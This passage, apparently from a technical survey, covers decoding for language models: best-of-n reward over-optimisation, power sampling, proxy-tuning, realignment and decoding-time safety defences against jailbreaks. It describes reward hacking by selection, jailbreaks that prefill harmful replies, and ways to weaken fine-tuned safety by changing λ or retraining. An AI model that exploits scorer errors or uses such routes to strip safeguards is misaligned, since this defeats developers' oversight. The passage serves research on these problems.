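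Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models to find out how much it helps to train the proxy on more data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and n goes up to 8,192. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score it reached at any n.

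This peak rose almost linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity grows very slowly, from 2.5 at 600 comparisons to 3.6 at 300,000, and it would reach only 4.4 at 300 million. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. Either way, each further improvement requires multiplying the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow only about as fast as log M, because stronger selection risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

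### Must quality rise and then fall?

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a theorem about the shape of the curve. They replace each proxy score with its rank among plain samples, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The theorem states that, as selection becomes stronger, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It has three conditions:

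- True quality is bounded and never negative.
- Stronger selection favours higher ranks consistently, so the ratio of an output's probability under stronger selection to its probability under weaker selection always rises with rank.
- The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with the strength of selection also rises with rank.

Best-of-n meets the last two conditions. Moving from n₁ to n₂ samples multiplies the probability of an output at rank u by (n₂/n₁) × u^(n₂−n₁), which rises with u when n₂ is larger. Which of four curves results depends on how true quality changes at the two ends of the proxy ranking:

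| At the lowest ranks, quality | At the highest ranks, quality | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with rank | Rises with rank | Steady improvement |
| Rises with rank | Falls with rank | Improvement, then decline (reward hacking) |
| Falls with rank | Rises with rank | Decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
| Falls with rank | Falls with rank | Immediate decline |

The theorem does not follow from these conditions, because they allow quality to change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose the only good answers have proxy ranks of 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.99 to 0.999. The chance of returning a good one is 21% with a single sample, 26% at n = 2, 11% at n = 10, 70% at n = 255 and 37% at n = 1,000. The theorem holds if true quality has a single peak or trough across the proxy ranking, as in the table of empty answers. Without that assumption, a developer who sees quality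 fall as n grows cannot conclude that it will keep falling.

Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hacking threshold" for the number of samples beyond which quality declines. In the empty-answer example, the threshold is n = 22. Their program HedgeTune calculates it from outputs that have both proxy and true scores. A developer might obtain the true scores once from an expensive judge. The data must include enough outputs at the top of the proxy ranking, where samples are scarce and the damaging errors occur.

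They also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws one sample plus a random number of extra samples from a Poisson distribution with average μ. In theory, the best trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence comes from multiplying each output's probability by e^(λ × score) and renormalising, where λ sets the strength. Sampling from that distribution directly is impractical for a language model, but Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of it, and a developer can adjust μ more finely than a whole number of samples. The method does not correct the scorer's errors, so with an average of 16 samples it would still return the empty answer about 3% of the time.

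Another method, soft best-of-n, draws a fixed number of samples and picks one at random, giving higher-scoring samples a higher probability. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using an artificial proxy that misranked only the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen setting gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In some of their tests with trained proxies, the proxy's scores conflicted with true quality at every strength of selection, and the best choice was not to select.

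### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Choosing a smaller n limits the damage but also gives up good answers that a larger batch would contain. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, keep the large batch and lower the scores of unusual answers instead. A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and its ratings may be unreliable outside that range. Their method, called caution, works as follows:

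1. Sample ordinary answers from the language model. These need no labels.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal state for those answers.
3. For each new candidate, measure the network's prediction error. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike those seen in training.
4. Select the candidate with the highest value of reward − λ × prediction error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

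Yu and colleagues tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B, with n up to 512. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
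| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. On one problem, the penalty moved a long, wrong solution from first to 996th out of 1,000 in the reward model's ranking. On another, a short, correct solution rose from 976th to first. A more accurate prediction network made the method worse, probably because it could also predict the internal states for unusual answers.

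On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model, so the reward model's ratings made the selection worse. Choosing the most familiar answer resembles minimum Bayes risk decoding and, like it, may reject a correct answer that is unusual. It also cannot detect a fault that is common in the model's ordinary samples, because that fault looks familiar. The tests used only one generator, with 3 billion parameters, and the best value of λ depends on how reliable the reward model is.

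### Selecting at every step

Some systems select during generation instead of waiting for complete answers. They generate several possible next steps, score each resulting partial solution and continue only the best ones. The scorer is usually a process reward model, which is trained to judge partial solutions.

Selection at every step can amplify a rare output much more than best-of-n can. Choosing one of four candidates makes a particular next step at most four times as probable. Over ten steps, a particular sequence can therefore become up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as probable. Best-of-16, which chooses once among 16 complete answers, makes any one answer at most 16 times as probable.

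Guided search also depends on scoring partial solutions, which is harder than scoring finished ones. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its process reward model on 23 sets of mathematical problems. Best-of-8 reached an average accuracy of 72.7%, while the best guided search reached 71.9% and used more computation. The correlation between the reward model's ratings and final correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Guided search has to rely on these less reliable early ratings, which best-of-n can ignore.

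More search can make this worse. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared guided search with repeated sampling. With one sample, guided search was over 20% ahead, but with 32 it was about 5% behind. The disadvantage was greater on harder problems. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) also describes cases where extra search lowers accuracy, and attributes them to imperfect rewards.

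Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain how the errors accumulate. More candidates make it more likely that at least one can still lead to the right answer, but they also add dead ends that may score too high. If the search keeps only dead ends at any step, it cannot recover. A 2% risk of this at each step would ruin about 45% of 30-step solutions.

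Random noise explains only part of the problem. In the theory described earlier, Dalal and colleagues predict that too many candidates will do harm, but they assume that only one candidate is correct, however many there are. If the share of correct candidates instead stays constant as the number grows, then by Gao and colleagues' argument, independent normal noise does not make larger batches worse. If larger batches still do worse, that points to systematic errors, such as a scorer that overrates a whole family of similar solutions.

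Joo and Klabjan designed their selection rule for such shared errors. It chooses the set of partial solutions with the highest value of:

total score − B × √(sum of similarities between all pairs in the set, counting each solution with itself)

B reflects how large the scorer's errors might be. Suppose two identical partial solutions score 0.9 each and a completely different one scores 0.8. With B = 0.3, the identical pair has a value of 1.8 − 0.3 × √4 = 1.20, while a mixed pair has a value of 1.7 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.28. The search therefore keeps the mixed pair, which makes a single scoring error less likely to spoil both partial solutions.

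With 16 candidates on MATH-500, ordinary guided search raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score to 72.4%, best-of-n raised it to 75.2%, and the new rule raised it to 76.8%. The new rule was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. Joo and Klabjan report average relative gains of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search, but most of the increase comes from two competition exams with only 30 problems each. On the larger benchmarks, the gains were at most about four percentage points.

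### Is the model, the selection or the scorer responsible?

Best-of-n can only return outputs that the model produces, and it raises the probability of any output by a factor of at most n. With n = 16, an output that plain sampling produces once in a billion draws would appear at most once in about 60 million. In the 1,000-answer example, the learned distribution already included the empty answer, the 500 samples usually contained it, and the scorer selected it by mistake. Removing the empty answer from the model, drawing a single sample, or correcting the scorer would each prevent the 63% failure rate.

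The swap test can trace misbehaviour to the decoder as a whole, but isolating the scorer's effect requires replacing only the scorer. When Yu and colleagues changed only the scoring rule, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 rose from 71.5% to 81.1%.

Gao and colleagues also kept the scorer fixed and varied the generator. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with. Yet the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. In their experiments, the amount of over-optimisation depended mainly on the scorer. The generator's own probabilities still matter, and training it to imitate the selected outputs would change them.

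With a sound checker, which accepts every correct answer and no wrong ones, drawing more samples can only help, apart from the extra computation. For example, a computer can check a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors together. If a model is right in 5% of samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is 56% with 16 samples and 99.4% with 100.

In Cinquin and colleagues' mathematics results, at least one of eight samples was correct for 79.8% of problems on average, while best-of-8 with the learned scorer achieved 72.7%. This suggests that a perfect checker would add about seven percentage points by picking correct samples that the scorer did not pick.

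An imperfect checker that only accepts or rejects answers need not make accuracy fall as n grows. Suppose 5% of samples are correct and accepted, and 1% are wrong but accepted. If the decoder returns an accepted answer at random, five in six of the answers it returns are correct whatever the value of n, and accuracy levels off at about 83% as n grows. If a scorer instead ranked those wrong answers above the correct ones, nearly all the returned answers would be wrong as n grew.

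## Can a behaviour be moved from the decoder into the weights and back?

A model and its decoder together define a probability distribution over outputs. The chain rule factors this distribution into next-token probabilities. A second model that had learned those probabilities would produce the same distribution of outputs under plain sampling.

In the 1,000-answer model, the empty answer has a probability of only 0.2%, but best-of-500 with a flawed scorer returns it 63% of the time. If a developer trains a new model to match those outputs perfectly, plain samples from the new model are also empty 63% of the time. This complicates the question of responsibility, because users cannot tell the two systems apart, yet the fault is in the decoder of one and the learned distribution of the other. Developers do train models this way, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and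 Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) cites several methods that teach a model to match the outputs of best-of-n.

In practice, a network trained to imitate a decoder matches it only approximately. If the decoder truncates, it gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax cannot do. Some decoders also imply next-token probabilities that depend on every possible continuation, and a network may not learn these probabilities well.

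### The target of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. To stop the model from drifting too far from the original, developers often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence between the two. The objective is then:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, give the distribution that maximises it:

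P*(y) = P_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of the complete output y, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 1% of the base model's outputs earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. At the optimum, the rewarded outputs have a total probability of 6.9% if β is 0.5 and 99.6% if β is 0.1.

A decoder can sample from the same distribution without training. It draws a plain sample from the base model, keeps it with probability e^((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise draws again. In the example, this takes about 7 draws per answer when β is 0.5 and about 100 when β is 0.1, while a model trained to the optimum would need only one.

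Tomihari and Sato obtain the power distribution as a special case by setting the reward of each output to its log-probability under the base model. The factor e^(r(y)/β) then equals P_base(y)^(1/β), so the optimum is the base distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1/3, the exponent is 4. A developer can therefore approach the power distribution either by changing how they sample from the base model or by training it with this reward.

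### Sharpening tokens or whole outputs

Lowering the temperature does not produce the power distribution. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. Each output that starts with A then has probability 0.06, and the one that starts with B has probability 0.4.

At a temperature of 0.5, the decoder squares the token probabilities. The weights for the first token become 0.36 for A and 0.16 for B, so the decoder picks A 69% of the time. If it squares the probabilities of whole outputs instead, the ten A outputs have a total weight of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the B output has 0.16, so it picks B 82% of the time.

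*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods differ by one factor for each candidate token. This factor is the sum, over every possible continuation, of the continuation's probability raised to the exponent. It is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so A's weight falls from 0.36 to 0.036. A temperature setting cannot supply this factor because it uses only next-token probabilities. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) shows that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for texts of two tokens.

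Favouring B helps if A leads to ten uncertain guesses and B to a calculation to which the model assigns high probability. It does harm if A leads to ten wordings of the right answer, for the same reason that an empty translation can be more probable than any single good one. In the 1,000-answer model, raising the exponent from 2 to 4 makes the empty answer about four times as common, so that it appears once in 63 draws. At an exponent of 16, it appears 98.5% of the time.

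Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive a formula for when a higher exponent α helps:

rate of change of accuracy with α = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × gap

The gap is the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, under the current power distribution. Sharpening improves accuracy while the gap is positive and reduces it while the gap is negative. In a test of five exponents from 1 to 16 on 20 mathematics problems, one problem needed an exponent of 16, while another reached perfect accuracy at 2. Using the best exponent for each problem would have raised average accuracy by 17 points over a fixed exponent of 4, although picking the best of five noisy measurements exaggerates the benefit.

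### The distortion that truncation adds

Truncation also changes the relative probabilities of the texts it keeps. Kempton and Burrell (2025), in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*, give an example in which a model continues "The cat sat on" and top-k keeps two tokens at each step. The first token can be "a", with probability 0.1, or "the", with probability 0.3. The two tokens kept after "a" together have 20% of the probability at that step, while the two kept after "the" have 80%.

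"The cat sat on a fence" has a probability of 0.01, and the four permitted texts have 0.26 in total. Removing the other texts and renormalising once would give this sentence 0.01/0.26, or 3.8%. Top-k renormalises at every step, which gives it 12.5%. Top-k multiplies the remaining probabilities by 5 after "a" but only by 1.25 after "the", so it raises the probability of a text more when the text passes through positions where truncation removed a lot of probability.

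Kempton and Burrell measured this effect, and the similar one caused by temperature, in pairs of 100-token texts from Llama 2 7B. They chose settings at which top-k, temperature and top-p renormalise by about the same amount on average. In half the pairs, the distortion changed the relative probability of the two texts by a factor of at least 5,600 with top-k, 74 with a temperature of 0.91, and 11 with top-p. When they removed the distortion from short samples, top-k gave as good a balance between probability and variety as top-p.

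A decoder can avoid the distortion by sampling without truncation and discarding any sample that contains a forbidden token. But if the permitted tokens have 95% of the probability at each step, only about one in 170 samples of 100 tokens is kept. A model trained on ordinary truncated samples would learn the distortion along with the truncation.

### Reasoning gains from sampling alone

In October 2025, Karan and Du reported that sampling from the power distribution can match much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning. They used an exponent of 4 and a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which revises a text repeatedly:

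1. Extend the text by 192 tokens, drawn at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and redraw everything after it.
3. Keep the new version with a probability that depends on how probable it is compared with the old one, after correcting for how likely the sampler was to propose each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the text is complete.

The comparison in step 3 needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so the sampler doesn't have to add up the probabilities of all possible texts. With enough revisions, its outputs would follow the power distribution exactly.

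They compared this with training the same models on mathematics problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
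| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, low temperature alone accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that power sampling adds. Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO was on HumanEval with another model, Phi-3.5-mini, which scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO. Part of that gap arose because GRPO made the model worse at programming, lowering its score from 21.3%.

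Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among k samples levelled off for GRPO as k grew, while power sampling did better and eventually matched the base model. Its main drawback is that it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues cut the delay more than tenfold by estimating their correction factor from a few sampled continuations.

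### Do the samplers reach the power distribution?

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (October 2026) argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that these samplers work by selecting high-probability texts and do not get close to the power distribution. They examined Power-SMC, which extends many candidate texts in parallel and periodically replaces low-weight ones with copies of the others. In a run with 64 candidates, only about eight still carried substantial weight after 64 tokens, and the finished texts had six distinct openings among them.

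A simpler method did almost as well as Power-SMC. It draws 16 texts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most probable. It scored 70.0% on MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models directly on the power distribution, using the log-probability reward described above. They still sampled from the trained models at a temperature of 0.25. In the table, best-of-n picks the sample with the highest average log-probability per token.

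| Model and benchmark | Low temperature | Best-of-n | Power-SMC | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 75.4% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.1% | 36.5% | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 41.7% | 43.8% | 46.6% | 43.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 29.4% | 28.7% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base, MATH-500 | 63.1% | 67.2% | 70.6% | Training failed |

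The gains were noisy and depended on the model. Training failed on the base model, whose outputs became far too short, because matching the power distribution more closely favours short texts. The samplers avoided this problem because they never matched the distribution that closely, just as ordinary beam search avoids empty translations by failing to find the most probable output.

However, selection may not explain all of the benefit. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu changed Karan and Du's sampler to redraw text from points where the model's uncertainty suddenly rises, which often mark a choice between approaches. The modified sampler beat best-of-n in most settings when both generated about the same number of tokens.

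### Training a model to replace the sampler

A study from the same month had more success in moving the sampler's gains into the weights. Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, trained a model on its own answers:

1. The model writes 16 candidate answers to a problem at a temperature of 0.25, in blocks of 64 tokens.
2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each block.
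3. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones.
4. Training raises the probability of the finished answers, with more emphasis on those the power distribution favours.

The method uses no correct answers and no reward model. On 250 MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training scored 66.8% with one answer per problem and 79.2% with a 16-candidate sampler. After training, it scored 78.4% with one answer per problem, recovering 11.6 points of the sampler's 12.4-point gain, or 94%. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points.

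These single answers still came from a temperature of 0.25, so the decoder was doing part of the work. A separate test with four answers to each of 200 problems shows how much:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 70.1% |
| After training | 73.3% | 78.5% |

Before training, lowering the temperature was worth 20 points. Afterwards it was worth 5, so most of its benefit had moved into the weights.

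Tomihari and Sato found a similar pattern with a simpler method. They stored outputs from Karan and Du's sampler for 500 problems and fine-tuned the same model on those outputs. The sampler raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 50.8% to 71.4%. With ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned model scored 64.3%, which is about two thirds of the way from 50.8% to 71.4%. At a temperature of 0.25, it scored 72.2%.

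Potraghloo and colleagues succeeded with a target that made one of Talwar and colleagues' models collapse. The models and training methods were different, and Potraghloo and colleagues also adjusted their sampler so that a candidate gains no advantage by stopping early. They trained for only 300 steps, with two problems per step. Their model therefore probably learned a useful approximation of the power distribution without its preference for short texts, in which case the approximation error helped.

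### Making a decoder imitate fine-tuning

Decoders can also reproduce the effects of training. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune a small model and apply the resulting change to a large one. At each step, the decoder combines the logits of three models:

logits = large untuned + (small tuned − small untuned)

The decoder multiplies the large model's probability for each token by the ratio of the fine-tuned small model's probability to the untuned small model's, then renormalises. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 5% to 40% in the small model, the decoder multiplies the large model's probability for that token by eight before renormalising.

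They applied this method, called proxy-tuning, to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, using the tuned and untuned 7-billion-parameter versions. The last column shows Meta's own tuned 70-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Untuned | Proxy-tuned | Directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Toxic outputs | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
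| School mathematics | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |

Averaged over five measures, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned models. It reproduced the manner of a chat model almost completely but only about half of the improvement in mathematics. The small tuned model scored 23.0% in mathematics, so there was less skill to transfer. With a small model fine-tuned on school mathematics, proxy-tuning raised the large model's score to 53.9%, compared with 67.9% for direct tuning on the same data.

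Proxy-tuning normally requires all three models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to bytes instead of tokens, so the models can have different vocabularies. The proxy-tuned Llama 3.1 model in that study outperformed both its base model and the small tuned model.

Decoding-time realignment, the method of Liu, Guo and colleagues, makes the strength of existing fine-tuning adjustable. At the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's is proportional to e^(r(y)/β). Raising this ratio to a power λ gives e^(λr(y)/β), which is what training with a penalty of β/λ would have produced. The decoder can therefore imitate weaker or stronger training by mixing the two models' logits:

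logits = λ × tuned + (1 − λ) × base

Suppose the first token begins a refusal 20% of the time in the base model and 80% of the time in the tuned one. The odds of a refusal are 1 to 4 in the base model and 4 to 1 in the tuned one, so tuning multiplied them by 16. The decoder multiplies the base odds by 16^λ, so the chance of a refusal is 50% at λ = 0.5 (a factor of 4) and 98.5% at λ = 2 (a factor of 256).

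Liu, Guo and colleagues asked Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, how to make a fake credit card. The reply gave instructions at λ = 0. At λ = 1/6, it expressed disapproval of crime and then offered a general overview. It advised against the idea at λ = 1, and at λ = 10 it contained a warning but was becoming incoherent. The formula is exact for whole outputs but approximate when applied token by token, because the decoder renormalises at every step. Even so, the researchers found that realigned models behaved much like retrained ones.

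### Cost, error and control

Because a developer can move a behaviour between the decoder and the weights, we cannot tell from a system's outputs alone which one is responsible. The swap test still gives a definite result for a particular system, but moving a behaviour changes which repairs will work. In the best-of-500 example, replacing the scorer fixes the original system but not the new model, because the new model has learned to return empty answers.

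Whether to put a behaviour in the weights or the decoder depends partly on how much computation each takes. Potraghloo and colleagues' training run generated 9,600 answers. A sampler with 16 candidates generates 15 more answers per question than a single draw does, so it would generate that many extra answers after 640 questions. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to update the weights. Training therefore takes less computation for a busy service, and sampling takes less for a behaviour that few users need. Proxy-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter ones adds about 20% to the computation for every token, while realignment doubles both decoding time and memory. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest using realignment to find a good strength and then retraining once at that value, which puts the behaviour back into the weights.

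Each move also introduces errors. Tomihari and Sato prove that a trained model's accuracy is at most √(KL/2) below that of the exact power distribution, where KL measures how far the model is from that distribution. A divergence of 0.02 nats could lower accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and to guarantee a loss of at most one point, the divergence would have to be no more than 0.0002 nats. The actual loss may be much smaller than these worst cases.

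Some moves are hard to reverse. If a model has learned to imitate greedy decoding perfectly, no decoder can recover the alternatives, because the new weights don't contain them, so the developer would have to go back to the old weights. But if the model has learned to imitate a temperature of 0.5 perfectly, sampling from it at a temperature of 2 restores the original probabilities.

Different people may also control the weights and the decoder. A company that serves a model from its own computers controls both. Outsiders can adjust such a model by proxy only if the service reveals token probabilities. Liu, Han and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and improved its answers about recent events, although they could see only the five most probable tokens at each step. People who download a model choose their own decoder, so they lose any behaviour that depended on the developer's decoder. If they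 also have the base model, they can weaken the effect of fine-tuning by changing λ, without any training.

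## Where should safety measures be placed?

Developers can put a safeguard in the model's weights, in the step that chooses tokens from the model's probabilities, in a check on the resulting text, or in rules about who may change the decoder's settings. The location affects which faults the safeguard can prevent, what drawbacks it has, and who can switch it off.

### The weights

Training changes the learned distribution, so it takes effect under every decoder and adds no computation when the model generates an answer. It is also the only one of these safeguards that people receive automatically when they download a model. It can't guarantee that an output will never appear, because softmax gives every text a nonzero probability. Most safety training also acts mainly on the first few tokens, so it does little once a harmful reply has started.

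Deeper safety training, which teaches a model to stop even after it has begun a harmful answer, helps but can make the model less useful. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, fine-tuned two chat models in this way. When given the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer to continue, Llama 2 7B gave a harmful answer in 34.2% of cases before the training and 4.5% after it. However, its score on school mathematics fell from 15.9% to 11.6%, and it refused 29.6% of harmless questions that sounded sensitive, up from 20.0%. The other model, Vicuna 7B, lost more than half of its mathematics score.

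Further training can also undo safety training, even when the new data are harmless, as Fraser and colleagues found.

### The token probabilities

A decoder can make a chosen token impossible by setting its probability to zero, which training cannot do. That guarantee covers only particular tokens, and most dangerous information can be worded in many ways. Decoding-time safeguards therefore usually raise the probability of refusing instead of banning words.

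In their survey of decoding methods, Wang and colleagues favour intervening during decoding because fine-tuning a model with tens of billions of parameters takes a lot of computation. Decoding methods also work with most language models.

An influential early example came from Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When a jailbreak made "Sure" the most probable first token, words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", were often still among the top candidates. Their method raises the probability of those words:

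1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, called the expert, on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests.
2. For each new token, list the most probable candidates from both models, and extend the lists until they have at least five tokens in common.
3. Score each shared token as p_original + α × (p_expert − p_original), with α = 3.
4. Choose the first two tokens of the reply by these scores, then return to ordinary decoding.

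Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 5%, while the expert gives them 2% and 95%. "Sorry" scores 0.05 + 3 × 0.90 = 2.75, and "Sure" scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.88 = −1.74. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, so the scores don't have to be probabilities. If both models give "Sure" 90%, as they might for a harmless request, the score for "Sure" stays at 0.90.

On Vicuna, six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 40% to 100% of the time without the method and 0% to 9% of the time with it. Generation took 7% longer, and the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, barely changed (6.70 to 6.63 out of 10). On Llama 2, where most of the attacks rarely worked even without the method, the score fell from 6.38 to 6.07.

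These success rates may be too favourable, because Xu and colleagues counted any response containing a stock refusal phrase as safe. They acknowledge that 31 of 250 responses first refused and then complied. Separate GPT-4 ratings of harmfulness also improved greatly, so the benefit is real, but changing two tokens cannot control the rest of an answer.

### Two later methods

*SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that acts on the whole reply. Banerjee and colleagues show the model harmful questions paired with safe answers, record the average activity of certain components, and add that pattern to the model's internal state when it answers a new question. They also fine-tune a second model to give harmful answers. At each step, the decoder takes the higher of the two models' probabilities for each possible token and subtracts most of it from the first model's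 probability, which penalises tokens that the harmful model favours.

On a benchmark of harmful instructions called HEx-PHI, the method reduced the rate of harmful responses in all four models tested:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.1% | 3.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 72.1% | 10.2% |
| Falcon 7B | 74.7% | 11.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1% | 34.6% |

General knowledge and mathematics scores fell by less than half a percentage point on Llama 2 and Mistral. But running a second model of the same size roughly doubles the computation, and the developer has to keep a model trained to be harmful, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

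The absolute figures depend heavily on how each study judges responses. Xu and colleagues tested the same Llama 2 model on the same benchmark and found that, without any defence, it complied with only 2% of the instructions. Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a response raised ethical concerns, which is a much broader question than whether the model complied, so their 49.1% is not the rate at which Llama 2 gave usable harmful instructions. Comparisons within each study are more reliable.

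Wang, Zhu and Cheng wanted the benefits of deeper training without retraining the large model, so they gave that training to TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and used it to guide models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their method builds on speculative sampling, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks all at once.

The decoder tracks how many of the small model's draft tokens the large model accepts. On harmless questions the two models mostly agree, so the decoder stays close to the large model's choices. If agreement over seven tokens is low, the small model may be refusing while the large one complies. The decoder then gives the small model more weight and also considers tokens that only the small model ranks highly.

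The table compares this method with SafeDecoding and with retraining the large model. The harmful answers come from the test that supplies the first 20 tokens.

| Safeguard | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers, Vicuna 7B | Mathematics, Llama 2 7B | Mathematics, Vicuna 7B | Harmless questions refused, Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 68.8% | 15.9% | 24.6% | 20.0% |
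| SafeDecoding | 34.6% | 68.8% | 14.6% | 15.5% | 28.4% |
| Retrained weights | 4.5% | 26.7% | 11.6% | 11.0% | 29.6% |
| Speculative safety-aware decoding | 5.8% | 10.3% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 20.8% |

SafeDecoding made no difference to the harmful answers, probably because its expert had learned only to refuse at the start of a reply. Guidance from the small model was about as safe as retraining for Llama 2 and safer for Vicuna, and it lowered mathematics scores less. It also shortened generation time by 8% to 29%. But with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the mathematics score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, so a weak guide can make a stronger model less accurate. Against other jailbreaks on Vicuna, guidance from the small model did slightly worse than SafeDecoding or retraining.

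False refusals are as hard to measure as harmful answers. In the last column, a language model judged whether Llama 2 had refused. When Wang, Zhu and Cheng searched for refusal phrases instead, SafeDecoding's rate was 65.6%. On the same questions, Banerjee and colleagues report 80.3% for SafeDecoding, 20.1% for their own method and 17.8% for the unmodified model. SafeDecoding refuses more harmless questions than the two later methods in all these measurements, but the size of the difference varies.

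### Checks on the output

A check on the output text works regardless of how the decoder produced it. It can catch a rare harmful answer that plain sampling drew, or one that a flawed scorer picked from a batch. If the check runs before the user sees anything, it can block every answer it recognises as harmful. It fails when harmful content takes a form it has not learned to recognise, or when someone spreads the content over several answers that each look harmless.

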